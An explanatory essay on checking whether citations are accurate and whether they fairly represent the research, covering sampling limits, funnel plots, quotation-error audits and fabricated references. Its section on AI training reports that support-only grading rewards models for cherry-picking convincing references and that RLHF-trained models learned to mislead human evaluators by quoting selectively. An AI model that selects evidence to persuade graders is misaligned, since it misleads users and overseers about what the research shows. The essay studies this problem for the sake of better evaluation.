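# Checking that citations are accurate and checking that they represent the literature

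## Two questions to ask of a list of citations

Readers, editors and developers of AI systems usually check a citation by comparing the source with the sentence that cites it. They can catch misquotations this way, but they can't tell whether the writer chose the sources fairly. A writer who quotes every source correctly can still give a false picture of the research.

In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop (2019) gives an example from her own talks on the genetics of children's language problems. She used to cite three twin studies, all of which found that identical twins shared a language disorder much more often than fraternal twins did. This points to a strong genetic component. In 2005, Hayiou-Thomas, Oliver and Plomin published a twin study in which twins of either kind seldom shared the disorder. Bishop had collaborated with them and knew the finding well,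 but she left it out of her talks "for a year or two" and noticed only when she checked the literature for a review she was writing.

Bishop's citations were accurate but misrepresented the literature. She attributes the lapse to confirmation bias, saying she had formed a clear view on heritability and "had difficulty remembering results that did not agree". She later returned to the 2005 study and found a plausible explanation for its result, so the conclusion of her talks may well have been right. Her audiences could not judge that for themselves because she had not told them there was a fourth study.

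### Fidelity and representativeness

Citation fidelity is whether a cited source supports what the writer attributes to it. If it doesn't, the citation is a quotation error. Representativeness is whether the cited sources, taken together, reflect the findings of all the research that bears on the claim. Bishop's talks described their sources accurately, but those sources didn't represent the literature. Cherry-picking is citing sources because of what they found and leaving out comparable ones that found otherwise, even unknowingly. Citation bias is the same pattern measured across many papers, where studies with some results tend to be cited more than comparable studies with other results.

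Fidelity is a relation between one sentence and one source. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort incorrect citations into nine categories, such as altered numbers, reversed findings and over-generalization. Every category describes a mismatch between a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper. A study that the writer left out has no citing sentence, so it fits none of the categories, including "Other". Checking representativeness requires comparing two sets of sources.

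The *cited set* is the set of sources that a text cites for a given claim. In Bishop's talks, it had three sources. A long review contains many cited sets, one for each claim it backs with sources.

The *relevant body* is all the sources that meet stated criteria for bearing on the claim, whether or not the writer cited them. If the criterion is "twin studies of developmental language disorder", Bishop's relevant body contained at least four studies. Setting the criteria before looking at results is wise, because it is usually easy to find a reason to exclude an inconvenient study.

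A *sampling frame* is the list from which a checker draws items to check, so a sample can't include anything missing from that list. Someone who spot-checks the citations in a talk is using those citations as the frame. No sample of Bishop's citations could have included the 2005 study, which was not among them.

A *systematic review* is a review whose authors search for all eligible studies, following a written protocol that specifies where to search and which studies are eligible. Its list of included studies is often the closest available match to the relevant body of literature. The review can also serve as an *independent search*, meaning one that doesn't use the text's citations or its author's search, though such searches also have errors.

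Citations can be accurate without representing the literature, and vice versa. Suppose ten trials have tested whether a tutoring programme raises reading scores, and three found a gain while seven found no difference.

| | The cited set reflects the ten trials | The cited set does not reflect the ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every source supports its sentence | The writer cites all ten, describes each correctly and concludes that most found no gain. | The writer cites the three trials that found a gain, describes each correctly and concludes that the programme works. |
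| Some source does not support its sentence | The writer cites all ten and concludes that most found no gain, but gives one trial's gain of 2 points as 12. | The writer cites the three trials that found a gain, adds one of the other seven as if it had found a gain too, and concludes that the programme works. |

The misprinted gain is embarrassing, but readers of that text still get the right idea of the research. The top right-hand text misleads readers about the research, even though each of its sentences agrees with its source.

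Bishop also describes a published case in which a citation was inaccurate and the selection of studies was unrepresentative. A 2013 paper stated, citing one study, that MRI studies report a smaller cerebellar vermis (the middle strip of the cerebellum) in autistic children. Bishop checked that study and saw that it had found no difference in absolute size. The vermis was small only relative to the rest of the cerebellum, which was larger than usual. A quick search then turned up a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, that covered 16 MRI studies. Five had found a larger cerebellum in autism and one had found a smaller one. Bishop found the first error by reading the cited paper, but she had to look elsewhere to find the second. Many researchers, she writes, take a published summary at face value, and even a scholar who reads all the cited work is unlikely to come across the studies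 that the summary left out.

A few missing studies can reverse a conclusion. Bishop imagines a series of experiments, each with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real (0.8/0.05), and a null result about a fifth as likely (0.2/0.95). Starting from even odds, three significant and three null results give odds of about 38 to 1 that the effect is real. Four more null results change the odds to about 13 to 1 against. Bishop had unpublished experiments in mind, but the calculation is the same if the four are published and the writer does not cite them.

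### Whether the source exists at all

Both questions assume that the cited source exists. Language models sometimes produce references to works that nobody wrote, and much recent checking is about finding these. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025 alone, based on the rise in titles they could not match compared with the years before language models were widely used.

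Checking that a reference exists is a weak test. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) judged 13 of 9,012 references in 50 survey papers to be fabricated, and notes that the audit does not establish whether the genuine ones support the claims they are cited for. Two of the 13 gave a real paper's identifier but garbled its title and authors, so a lookup by identifier would have confirmed them.

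In practice, a review can pass one of the three checks and fail another. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared reviews written by three AI tools. Every article the tools named existed, but NotebookLM altered seven quotations, which is a failure of fidelity. Codex cited 27 articles, NotebookLM 41 and Claude 79. Of the 18 articles that the study classed as substantial, Codex cited 13 and Claude cited all 18, largely because it cited most of what was available. The two human reviewers disagreed about which review was best.

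### Which claims need which check

How much checking a sentence needs depends on what it claims. "Smith found X" is a claim about Smith's paper, so a checker can settle it by opening the paper, however many other people looked for X and failed to find it. "Studies show X" and "the evidence favours X" are claims about a body of research, so the checker has to confirm both that the cited studies found X and that the relevant research as a whole favours it.

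Many sentences fall somewhere in between. "Some studies have found X" needs only a couple of faithful citations if read literally, but readers often don't read it that way. "No study has found X" depends almost entirely on the search, because the only thing to cite for it is someone else's search. A plain statement with a citation, such as "tutoring raises reading scores (Smith)", is grammatically a claim about the world, and a checker should probably treat it like "the evidence favours X". Bishop's talks are another example. "This study found a strong genetic component" needs only fidelity, but when it is said of three studies in a row, to an audience that assumes the speaker knows the field, it amounts to "studies show".

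Neither check establishes that X is true. The relevant literature may itself be lopsided, for instance because journals rejected null results, and a faithful summary will then be lopsided too.

### Two meanings of "citation recall"

The AI literature sets a trap here, because "citation recall" has two meanings that have little to do with each other. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that answer questions in prose with citations. They defined citation recall as

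$$\frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{statements that need a citation}}$$

and citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Both are measures of fidelity. When Liu, Zhang and Liang give an average recall of 51.5%, they mean that about half of the sentences had full support. They do not mean that the engines cited half of what there was to cite.

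Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RWGBench*, use the same words for something else. Their benchmark tests AI systems on writing the "related work" section of a computer science paper. If $C_g$ is the set of papers that the system cites and $C_r$ the set that the human authors cited, then citation recall is

$$\frac{|C_g \cap C_r|}{|C_r|}$$

Their scheme has a separate score for whether a cited paper supports its sentence. In the tutoring example, a writer who cites only the three trials with gains, and describes them correctly, gets 100% by Liu, Zhang and Liang's formula. The same text gets 30% by Xie and colleagues' formula when it is measured against a list of all ten trials.

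Other papers are no more consistent in their terms. Of two tests of AI-written surveys, *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) uses "citation recall" for support, while *SurGE* (2025) uses "recall" for the overlap with an expert's reference list. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), an overview of such metrics, also uses "citation recall" for support and lists "citation overlap" as a name for the match with a gold-standard list. *Literature coverage* is a clearer name for the share of the relevant literature that a text cites.

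*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small research agent that, in one configuration, scored 0.581 for faithfulness to its cited sources and 0.396 for recall. The paper says an agent with high faithfulness and low recall is "confidently citing the wrong things", and warns that a single citation score would count this as success.

A list of citations can have high coverage without being representative. A writer who cites only the seven trials without a gain has 70% coverage but hides every positive result, while one who cites one trial with a gain and two without has 30% coverage but gives a fair picture. The benchmarks are also limited because their $C_r$ is a list that a person chose. *SurGE* treats the expert's list as a proxy for expert consensus and does not assume that it is complete. But if the human authors cherry-picked, a system that reproduces their selection exactly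 gets full marks. Xie and colleagues add a "soft" recall that gives partial credit for reasonable alternatives, judged by comparing titles and abstracts. It gives no credit for contradiction, so citing a dissenting study that the authors left out could add very little to a system's score.

### Why graders usually get only the fidelity question

Developers who have people grade AI answers generally ask them whether the citations support the text. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) explains why. It describes an OpenAI model that browsed the web, collected passages and wrote answers from them, and was trained using human judgments of those answers. The passages let the graders judge accuracy without "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for comparing a claim with a set of sources than for deciding whether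 the claim is true, so graders agree more often and their judgments make better training data.

DeepMind took the same approach with GopherCite, a model that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any information beyond what was on the screen to be convinced. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* suggests that graders ask whether they could accurately put "according to the citation" in front of the statement. Its graders spent about four minutes on each answer with citations, including rating its fluency and usefulness, and pairs of graders agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement.

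The task has changed little since then. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers judged 80 claims, and could mark a claim as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every part of it. The guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) have annotators compare each sentence of an AI-written report with the plan, notes and source list that the system produced, and recommend using Ctrl+F to find the matching passage. Those documents don't include sources the system never found. To judge whether the citations represent the literature, a grader would have to search it for missing sources, which on a contested question takes expertise and much more than four minutes.

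Nakano and colleagues write that the procedure behind this saving also "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", whether or not those references reflect a fair assessment of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. Menick and colleagues likewise found that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative collections. Both teams suggested debate as a possible remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

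Some later writers still put fidelity first. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automating the stages of research, lists faithful citation and complete coverage as separate weaknesses of AI literature reviews and calls faithfulness the binding constraint. That seems right for sentences like "Smith found X", but it is harder to accept for a literature review, which consists largely of claims about what the research shows. The guide also warns that when a review misses a competing method, the omission "propagates silently" into the later stages of a project.

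## Why sampling the cited sources cannot reveal cherry-picking

Suppose researchers have published 60 studies of whether a drug prevents migraine. Twenty found that it does (call these positive) and 40 found no effect (null). A writer reviews the research, cites 18 of the positive studies and two of the null ones, and concludes that the drug works. An editor deciding whether to trust the review has time to read only some of the studies.

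### Checking the 20 citations

The obvious approach is to draw some of the 20 citations at random and compare each with its source. This works well for misquotation. Suppose the writer misquoted five of the 20, an invented figure (auditors have measured real ones). If the editor draws ten, the chance of missing all five errors is the number of ways to draw ten from the 15 sound citations, divided by the number of ways to draw ten from all 20. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

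$$1-\frac{\binom{15}{10}}{\binom{20}{10}} = 1-\frac{3003}{184756} \approx 0.98$$

Even five draws would catch an error 81% of the time.

Now suppose the writer quoted all 20 studies correctly. Whether the editor checks ten citations or all 20, each will agree with its source. But the writer left out 38 null studies, so the review still contradicts two-thirds of the research. The editor samples only from the cited studies, so even the largest sample can't include the omitted ones.

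Financial auditors have the same problem, because a company's accounts can be wrong through false entries or missing ones. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, warns that an auditor can't detect omitted items "by sampling the recorded items" and has to draw from a source that includes them. To look for unrecorded bills, the auditor can sample the company's later payments and trace them back. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents. The standard also separates the risk of an unlucky sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from risks that remain even if the auditor examines every item. One of its examples of the second kind is trying to find unrecorded debts by confirming the recorded ones.

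Auditors define a population as both the data they sample from and the data they want to draw conclusions about, according to *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator. For an editor who spot-checks citations, the two differ, because the sample comes from the 20 cited studies while readers want a conclusion about all 60 in the literature.

### Sampling from all 60 studies

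Suppose the editor gets hold of a list of all 60 studies. In practice this takes an independent search, which will miss some studies, but assume for now that the list is complete. Of the 60, 38 are null studies that the review omits and 22 are not. If the editor draws five, the chance of hitting at least one omitted null study is

$$1-\frac{\binom{22}{5}}{\binom{60}{5}} = 1-\frac{26334}{5461512} \approx 0.995$$

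An omitted null study shows only that a review is incomplete. A review with room for 20 of 60 studies has to leave out 40. A fair writer might cite seven positive studies and 13 null ones, which is as close as 20 citations can get to the proportions in the literature. That review still omits 27 null studies, and an editor who draws five of the 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. The editor would therefore flag the fair writer almost as often as the cherry-picker.

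The two reviews differ in how much their citation rates depend on a study's result. The cherry-picker cited 90% of the positive studies and 5% of the null ones, while the fair writer cited 35% and 32.5%, respectively. So for each study drawn, the editor has to record both its result and whether the review cites it.

Suppose the editor draws 15 studies from the 60, checks them against the cherry-picked review and gets this:

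| | Cited | Not cited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found an effect | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Found no effect | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The review cites four of the five positive studies and one of the ten null ones. With numbers this small, the editor should ask whether chance could have produced the gap. Fisher's exact test answers this by counting. If a study's result made no difference to whether the writer cited it, the five cited studies would be like five drawn blindly from the 15. There are $\binom{15}{5} = 3003$ ways to draw five from 15. Fifty of them give four positive studies and one null one (five ways to pick the four, times ten ways to pick the one), and a single draw gives all five positive studies. The chance of a split at least this lopsided is therefore

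$$p = \frac{50+1}{3003} \approx 0.017$$

or about one in 59. This is the chance of seeing such a table if the writer ignored results. It is not the chance that the writer ignored results.

The sample of 15 is enough here because the selection is so extreme. If the editor always draws five positive and ten null studies, the test will give a p-value below 0.05 about 95% of the time. If a writer selects less heavily, citing 12 of the 20 positive studies and eight of the 40 null ones, the same test detects the selection only about 17% of the time, so a small sample that shows no selection is weak evidence that there was none. Checking all 60 studies would detect this selection too, with a p-value of about 0.003.

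A gap in citation rates also doesn't show the writer's motive, and it may have an innocent cause. For example, most of the null studies may have been small pilots, which the writer had decided to exclude. The editor can test this by applying the writer's rule to the studies in the sample. If the rule would also exclude several of the positive studies that the review cites, it doesn't explain the gap.

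### Three lists to draw from

So far the editor has had two sampling frames, the studies the writer cited and the studies that exist. A useful frame between these is the studies the writer retrieved. Suppose the writer's search found 19 of the positive studies and 11 of the null ones.

| The editor draws from | What the list holds | What the editor can discover | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
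| What the writer cited | 18 positive, 2 null | Misquotations | All 40 uncited studies |
| What the writer retrieved | 19 positive, 11 null | The 10 studies that the writer found and left out | The 30 studies that the search missed |
| What exists | 20 positive, 40 null | Both kinds of omission | Studies that nobody published |

By comparing the full list with the retrieved list, the editor can work out where the selection happened. The search found 95% of the positive studies and 27.5% of the null ones, so a positive study was about 3.5 times as likely to be found. The writer then cited 18 of the 19 positive studies found and two of the 11 null ones, so a positive study, once found, was about 5.2 times as likely to be cited. Multiplying the two ratios gives the 18-fold gap between the 90% of positive studies cited and the 5% of null ones.

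The difference matters because it determines the remedy. A writer who found nine null studies and dropped them owes readers an explanation. If the search missed 29 null studies, the writer needs a better search. A writer who searched only for phrases like "prevents migraine" might cite every study the search returned, and comparing the citations with the search results would then reveal no problem.

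Human writers seldom keep a full record of what they retrieved, but AI systems can log it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, used such logs to study deep research agents, AI systems that search in several rounds and then write a report with citations. What an agent reads early affects its later queries, which documents it opens and when it stops, so the documents it reads are a selective sample even if nobody intended that.

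They score each document between −1 and 1 for the direction of its evidence. They then compare the average score of the documents the agent read with the average for a fixed *candidate pool* of all the documents available to the agent. In the migraine example, scoring positive studies 1 and null studies 0 gives an average of 0.9 for the cited set and 0.33 for all 60 studies.

Xiao and colleagues gave a publicly available agent the same pool of documents in two orders, one with the supporting documents ranked first and one with the opposing documents ranked first. After the agent had read two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. By the fourth round, the agent had issued different queries in 64% of the paired runs. The agent could have quoted every document correctly in both runs of a pair.

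The researchers also tried to correct for the agent's selection of documents. Their method predicts a score for every document in the pool, then adjusts the result using the documents the agent read. Among these, a document the agent was unlikely to pick counts for more, because it represents similar documents the agent didn't read. This cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. But the predictions alone, without any information from the agent's reading, cut it to 0.24, so nearly all of the gain came from having the full list of documents. The pool was also fixed in advance, and Xiao and colleagues say it does not represent the whole web.

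Reweighting can't help with documents that the agent had no chance of picking. For those, the method gives a range, and an editor can calculate one the same way. Suppose the editor knows that 40 uncited studies exist but not what they found. The share of positive studies could be anywhere from 18 of 60 (30%), if all 40 were null, to 58 of 60 (97%), if all 40 were positive. Reading the cited studies more carefully won't narrow that range. An editor who has only the review doesn't know that there are 40 others, so can't work out the range.

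### Warning signs among the cited studies

An editor can sometimes become suspicious without an independent search, because the cited studies look odd by themselves.

One sign is that they agree too well. If each study had an even chance of finding an effect, the probability of 18 or more positive results in 20 would be

$$\frac{190+20+1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

This depends heavily on the assumption of an even chance, however. If the drug works and each study had a 90% chance of detecting the effect, 18 or more positive results would turn up about two-thirds of the time. Near-unanimity is normal when large studies test for an obvious effect, so before treating it as suspicious, the editor needs to know whether the studies were small and the effect subtle.

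*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) describes a more refined tool, the funnel plot, in detail. Each study is a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis. Large studies cluster at the top and small ones scatter widely below, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty.

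Shading the plot by statistical significance shows whether a gap falls where results would not have been significant. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) includes a shaded plot of trials that compared SSRIs, a class of antidepressant, with placebo. The plot has a gap where trials would have found nothing significant and made the drugs look worse. That makes it more plausible that someone held back results, though Page and colleagues stress that a lopsided plot is not proof of bias.

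A plot can be lopsided for several other reasons. Small trials may have weaker methods that inflate their results, or may recruit sicker patients who benefit more. Sterne and colleagues discuss trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack. Small trials suggested that it saved lives, and then a very large one, ISIS-4, found no benefit. The plot is clearly lopsided, but many of the small favourable trials were not statistically significant, so a preference for significant results can't fully explain it. Sterne and colleagues find it plausible that the small trials were flawed or that ordinary care had improved by the time of the large one.

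A symmetrical plot isn't strong evidence against bias either. Tests for asymmetry often miss real bias, and Sterne and colleagues advise against using them with fewer than ten studies. Many of the sets of studies cited in an ordinary review are smaller than that.

The most useful sign of cherry-picking is often in the text of the cited papers. One of the 18 positive studies may mention in its introduction that several earlier trials found no effect, and list them. In that case, reading the cited sources does reveal an omission, without a database search. But the editor still has to read the omitted trials, and needs a fuller list to tell whether the writer left them out because of their results. Reference lists are also selective. The positive studies may cite mostly each other, and none of them could cite a trial published later. An editor who finds no contrary work mentioned in the cited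 papers therefore can't conclude that there is none.

### Why these signs don't show who made the selection

Consider three ways in which the migraine review could have come to cite 18 positive studies and two null ones:

- Researchers published 60 studies, and the writer left out 38 null studies and two positive ones.
- Researchers ran 60 studies but published only these 20, and the writer cited them all.
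- Researchers ran only these 20 studies, the drug works, and 18 of them detected it.

The writer cherry-picked only in the first case. The second is publication bias, in which whether a study gets published depends on its results, and in the third nothing is wrong. But the 20 cited studies, their results and their funnel plot are the same in all three, so no calculation on the cited set can tell the cases apart. An odd remark in one of the papers might distinguish them, but only by pointing to something outside the set.

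Some of the literature uses "publication bias" for both kinds of selection. *Ten simple rules for interpreting and evaluating a meta-analysis* (2023) applies the term when researchers don't submit their results, when journals decline them, and when the reviewers' own search or selection leaves a publication out. *Assessment of publication bias, selection bias, and unavailable data in meta-analyses* (Ahmed, Sutton and Riley, 2012) distinguishes the two, using "reviewer selection bias" when reviewers deliberately seek data from only some of the existing studies and those studies don't reflect the whole.

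Ahmed, Sutton and Riley examined 31 meta-analyses that pooled the original patient data from several trials. In 22 of them, the reviewers had searched systematically for all relevant trials, which rules out reviewer selection. Reviewer selection could have affected the other nine. In six of those, the reviewers didn't say how they had found their trials, and in three they described a selective approach, with one covering only trials sponsored by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. A systematic search doesn't rule out publication bias, though, and in 20 of the 31 the reviewers had sought data only from fully published trials.

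In one of their cases, interpreting the plot depended on information from outside it. A meta-analysis had pooled trials of whether heart attack patients do better if they get a certain anti-clotting drug early. Ahmed and colleagues drew a funnel plot of 13 trials and found it lopsided (p = 0.016). The pooled odds ratio for good blood flow with early treatment was 2.02. Adjusting for the asymmetry reduced it to 1.18, which was no longer statistically significant. Ahmed and colleagues suspected publication bias, and could set reviewer selection aside because they knew that the reviewers had searched systematically and asked for data from every trial they found. The plot could have looked exactly the same if the reviewers had instead discarded a few small, unfavourable trials.

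Even when a sign points to the right cause, it doesn't show how many studies are missing or what they found. Statisticians have devised corrections for missing studies, but Page and colleagues recommend them only for testing how much a result depends on assumptions about those studies, not for estimating the true effect. Many of these corrections rely most on the largest studies, partly because a large trial is hard to hide. That reason is weaker when a reviewer may have cherry-picked the studies, because a reviewer can leave out a large trial as easily as a small one.

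Learning what a set of sources omits requires looking outside it. *Publication of Randomized Clinical Trials in Pediatric Research* (2018) included results from both published and unpublished trials. A funnel plot of the published trials alone was significantly asymmetric (p = 0.04), but a plot of all the trials was not (p = 0.20). The change is modest, but it came from adding actual trials, which nobody could have reconstructed from the published ones.

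### What support-only checks reward

An editor's spot-check affects one review, but when developers use the same kind of check to train an AI system, it affects everything the system writes. If graders check only whether the cited sources support the claims, the system loses marks for misquoting sources but not for cherry-picking them.

The lack of a penalty pushes a writer towards cherry-picking only if there is also something to gain from it. There would be, for instance, if graders prefer a confident answer that cites 18 supporting studies to a hesitant one that reports seven studies for and 13 against, as many probably do. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so the writer can learn to cherry-pick without intending to.

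OpenAI saw the problem in 2021, when it trained WebGPT, its early web-browsing model. The strongest version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one ranked highest by a second model trained on human preferences. If people preferred a selective answer to a balanced one, this procedure would tend to keep the selective answer. Nakano and colleagues asked graders to judge whether answers were supported, coherent and relevant, and whether their references were trustworthy, but didn't ask them to search for what was missing.

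When OpenAI announced WebGPT in 2021, it gave the same warning about cherry-picked references as the research paper, and wrote that having models cite their sources "will not be enough" in the long run. It also hoped that debate would help. In a debate about the migraine drug, the model arguing against it would have a reason to find the null studies. The judge could still compare claims with sources, but would have sources from both sides. Researchers have since tested versions of this idea.

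*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the incentive argument. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the study, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators, who also had the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's tactics included quoting fragments of the passage that favoured the wrong answer.

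The experiment is only partly about cherry-picking. Wen and colleagues didn't count how often the model quoted selectively, and the model also made up evidence, as it had before training. It selected from one passage that the evaluators could read themselves, whereas a reader of the migraine review doesn't have the 40 uncited studies at hand. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct rather than for convincing people, it misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

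More recent training methods often use a language model as the grader, but many still ask it about support. DR Tulu is an open deep research agent that Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained partly with a citation reward. For each claim, the grader rates how well the cited passages support it and whether they are relevant. The two ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is

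$$0.6 \times (\text{average score of the claims}) + 0.4 \times (\text{share of citations that point to a retrieved passage})$$

Suppose the migraine review makes 20 claims, each with one real citation. If it describes every study correctly, it gets the full reward of 1, the same as the fair review. If the writer misquotes five studies so badly that those claims score zero, the average falls to 0.75 and the reward to 0.85. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights. Its grader sees a question, a statement and a passage from a document, and judges whether the passage supports the statement.

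*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also rewards support from cited web pages, but its training questions leave little room for cherry-picking. They are puzzles in which the agent identifies a series of hidden people or things on the way to one answer, so there is usually no conflicting research to choose from.

The citation reward is also only one part of DR Tulu's training. Most of the guidance comes from rubrics, which list what a good answer to a given question should contain. A language model writes the first rubrics from the results of a web search on the question. During training, it adds more after comparing several of the agent's attempts, including what each attempt found. If one attempt found the null migraine studies, a new rubric could require every later answer to mention them. The rubrics can therefore penalise omission, but only of studies that the initial search or one of the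 agent's attempts retrieved.

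## Audits of whether cited sources are quoted accurately

Medical researchers have been auditing quotations since 1985, usually in the journals of their own specialty. In these audits a "quotation" is any passage that cites a source for something, whether or not it repeats the source's words. The standard design has four steps:

1. Choose some journals and draw references at random from the lists at the end of their articles.
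2. Get hold of each source. If nobody can trace it, leave it out of the count.
3. Find where the article cites the source, and have raters who know the field compare the two. The better audits use two raters working independently.
4. Class each mismatch as major or minor.

An error is major if the source contradicts the claim, doesn't support it or is about something else. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives examples. One article stated that its subjects' blood lead levels were below those usually associated with poor kidney function, but its source was a study of lead-poisoned rats whose kidneys still worked badly after their blood lead had fallen to normal. Minor errors leave the meaning roughly intact, as when an article mentions "42 patients" and the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

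Minor errors can be hard to distinguish from major ones. Mogull's examples of minor errors include a statement that blood levels of retinol (vitamin A) had no association with cancer, when the source had found no association with *breast* cancer. Many readers would call that a major error.

Auditors also differ over whether to count *secondary quotations* as minor errors. In a secondary quotation, an author cites a review article for a finding from an original study. The claim may be correct, but readers who look it up find another citation instead of the evidence.

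### How many quotations are wrong

The best current estimate of the quotation error rate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 audits covering 32,074 quotations. An estimated 16.9% of quotations contained errors (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% contained major errors (6.4% to 10.0%).

The average error rate is a poor guide to the rate in any particular journal. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new audit of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation seems to reflect real differences between journals. Mogull compares two audits of orthopaedic journals, done about two years apart, that found error rates of 34% and 18%. The rates for the two journals included in both audits barely changed.

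Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in the accuracy of quotations published between 1984 and 2022. The estimated trend is almost flat, but the confidence interval ranges from a fall of about 3% a year in the odds of an error to a rise of about 2%. Either rate would add up to a large difference over four decades, so the data don't rule out a slow change.

Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had arrived at a much higher figure. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 audits and estimated that 25.4% of references had errors and 11.9% had major ones. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new way of counting to those 28 audits, the overall error rate came out at 17.0%. Almost all of the drop between the two estimates therefore comes from the change in denominator, so it is little evidence that authors have become more careful.

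An article lists each source once but may cite it several times. One of the orthopaedic audits sampled 200 references, which the articles had cited 398 times, and Mogull counts 136 errors among those citations. That is 68 errors per 100 references, or an error in 34% of citations. Many auditors divided errors by references and called the result a percentage, although in principle it could exceed 100.

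Mogull recalculated the error rate from 15 audits of original research articles. The auditors had found 804 errors for 3,337 references, or 24 per 100. Most had not reported how many quotations they checked, so Mogull estimated the total using the average of 1.66 quotations per reference from four audits that had. This gave 5,535 quotations and an error rate of 14.5%. Mogull also removed secondary quotations from the error count wherever the data allowed.

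| Review | Year | Audits pooled | Errors counted out of | Secondary quotations | Total errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | Included where auditors counted them | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull | 2017 | 15 | Quotations, often estimated | Mostly excluded | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas | 2025 | 46 | Quotations, often estimated | Included where auditors counted them | 16.9% | 8.0% |

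The correction may go too far. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for 22 of their 46 audits, using an average of 1.56 per reference. Those 22 audits had a pooled error rate of 12.7%, compared with 21.5% for the other 24. If an auditor recorded at most one error per reference, dividing by all the quotations can make the rate too low. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 undoes the adjustment and gives about 20%, close to the rate in the other audits. Baethge and Jergas think their figure is more likely too low than too high. "One in five" seems about as defensible as "one in six".

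The estimates for major errors are firmer than those for minor errors, partly because raters agree on major errors more often. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.73 in the seven audits for which Baethge and Jergas had figures. But in the one audit Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures for minor errors, the kappa for minor errors was 0.26.

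Audits outside medicine have found similar rates. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In the first, about 19% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were inaccurate. In the second, 25% of 250 citations in journals such as *Nature* and *Science* were inaccurate.

It is less clear how much harm the errors do. In a 2020 study, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5% to be negligible. A misquotation doesn't by itself invalidate a paper, though, and Jergas and Baethge think science may work reasonably well despite such errors. In some cases it apparently hasn't, such as one Greenberg traced in 2009, in which speculative claims about Alzheimer's disease became accepted facts as papers cited one another.

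### References to works that don't exist

These error rates exclude invented references, because auditors drop sources that nobody can trace. Finding invented references takes a different kind of audit. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports one that covered 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number that the main US index of medical papers assigns to each entry. Software compared the title in each of these references with the title listed under that number in PubMed or a similar index. A language model then screened the mismatches to remove garbled or shortened titles, and the software searched four databases for the rest. The researchers called a title a reference error if it appeared under another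 number and fabricated if it appeared nowhere.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report on the audit, adds that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references and that review articles had a higher rate than other papers. The rise is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in what PubMed indexes. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected.

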